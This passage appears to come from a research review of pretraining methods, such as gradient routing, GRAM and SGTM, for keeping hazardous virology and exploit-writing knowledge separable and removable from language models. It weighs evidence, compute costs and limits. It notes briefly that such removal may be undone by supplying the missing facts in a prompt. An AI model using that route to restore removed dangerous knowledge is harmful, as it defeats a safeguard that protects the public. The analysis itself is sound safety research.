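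The cybersecurity domain matches hazardous knowledge even less closely. It consists of arXiv papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the core text contains 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Exploits are programs, and code repositories often contain them. Removing the papers could make a model worse at predicting "attack success rate" without making it much worse at finding a flaw in a program.

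Roland et al. and Shilov et al. both measure success by loss, which they acknowledge may not reflect performance on tasks. Their models were mostly too small to attempt anything dangerous. Jin et al. used much larger models and the WMDP questions, which are closer to hazardous knowledge but still multiple-choice. Shilov et al. also expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable to someone putting the missing facts in the prompt.

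### Do labels supply a missing condition?

Routing changes the update rule. Ordinary training spreads a correction over all the weights that can help, but routing keeps some of them from changing, whether or not this raises the loss. Labels don't make virology and general biology vary independently, and they don't make any resource scarcer.

The costs support the view that labels override a missing condition. In the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often domain text could update the core. The table gives the compute ratios at the two extremes:

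| Domain batches that update the core | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting the core learn from every topic improved the model on everything, including the topics the developer wanted to remove, so the shared solution is better by the standard pretraining uses. A developer who wants separate parts has to accept a slightly worse model or train longer to make up the difference.

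Still, GRAM requires only partial independence. The core is active on virology text, and the module only has to add what the core lacks. That takes text that covers general biology without virology, which is plentiful on the web. The web lacks text that covers virology without general biology, but that would matter only if the module had to work alone. Deleting the module harms virology, while deleting the core would harm everything, including virology, so the arrangement could never show a double dissociation. GRAM builds in something closer to a division between shared skills and a domain-specific remainder.

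Absorption is the best argument that labels also supply something ordinary training could use. In the half-labelled test, nothing forced the unlabelled virology into its module, yet much of it seems to have gone there. The neurons in a layer of an ordinary network start out alike, and none has an early advantage in virology. Labels may provide that initial difference, which gradient descent then reinforces. EMO's experts suggest something similar, since a rule about which experts a document may use was enough to divide them by subject without subject labels. But the GRAM and SGTM runs included labelled text throughout, so they don't show whether the division would last without it.

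Roland and colleagues caution that clean separation may be impossible with any method if the unwanted abilities overlap heavily with the wanted ones. Cloud and colleagues make a similar point, and claim only that routing might allow a better trade-off. This overlap probably matters more for exploit-writing than for virology, because even perfect labels on security text would not affect the skills a model learns from ordinary code.
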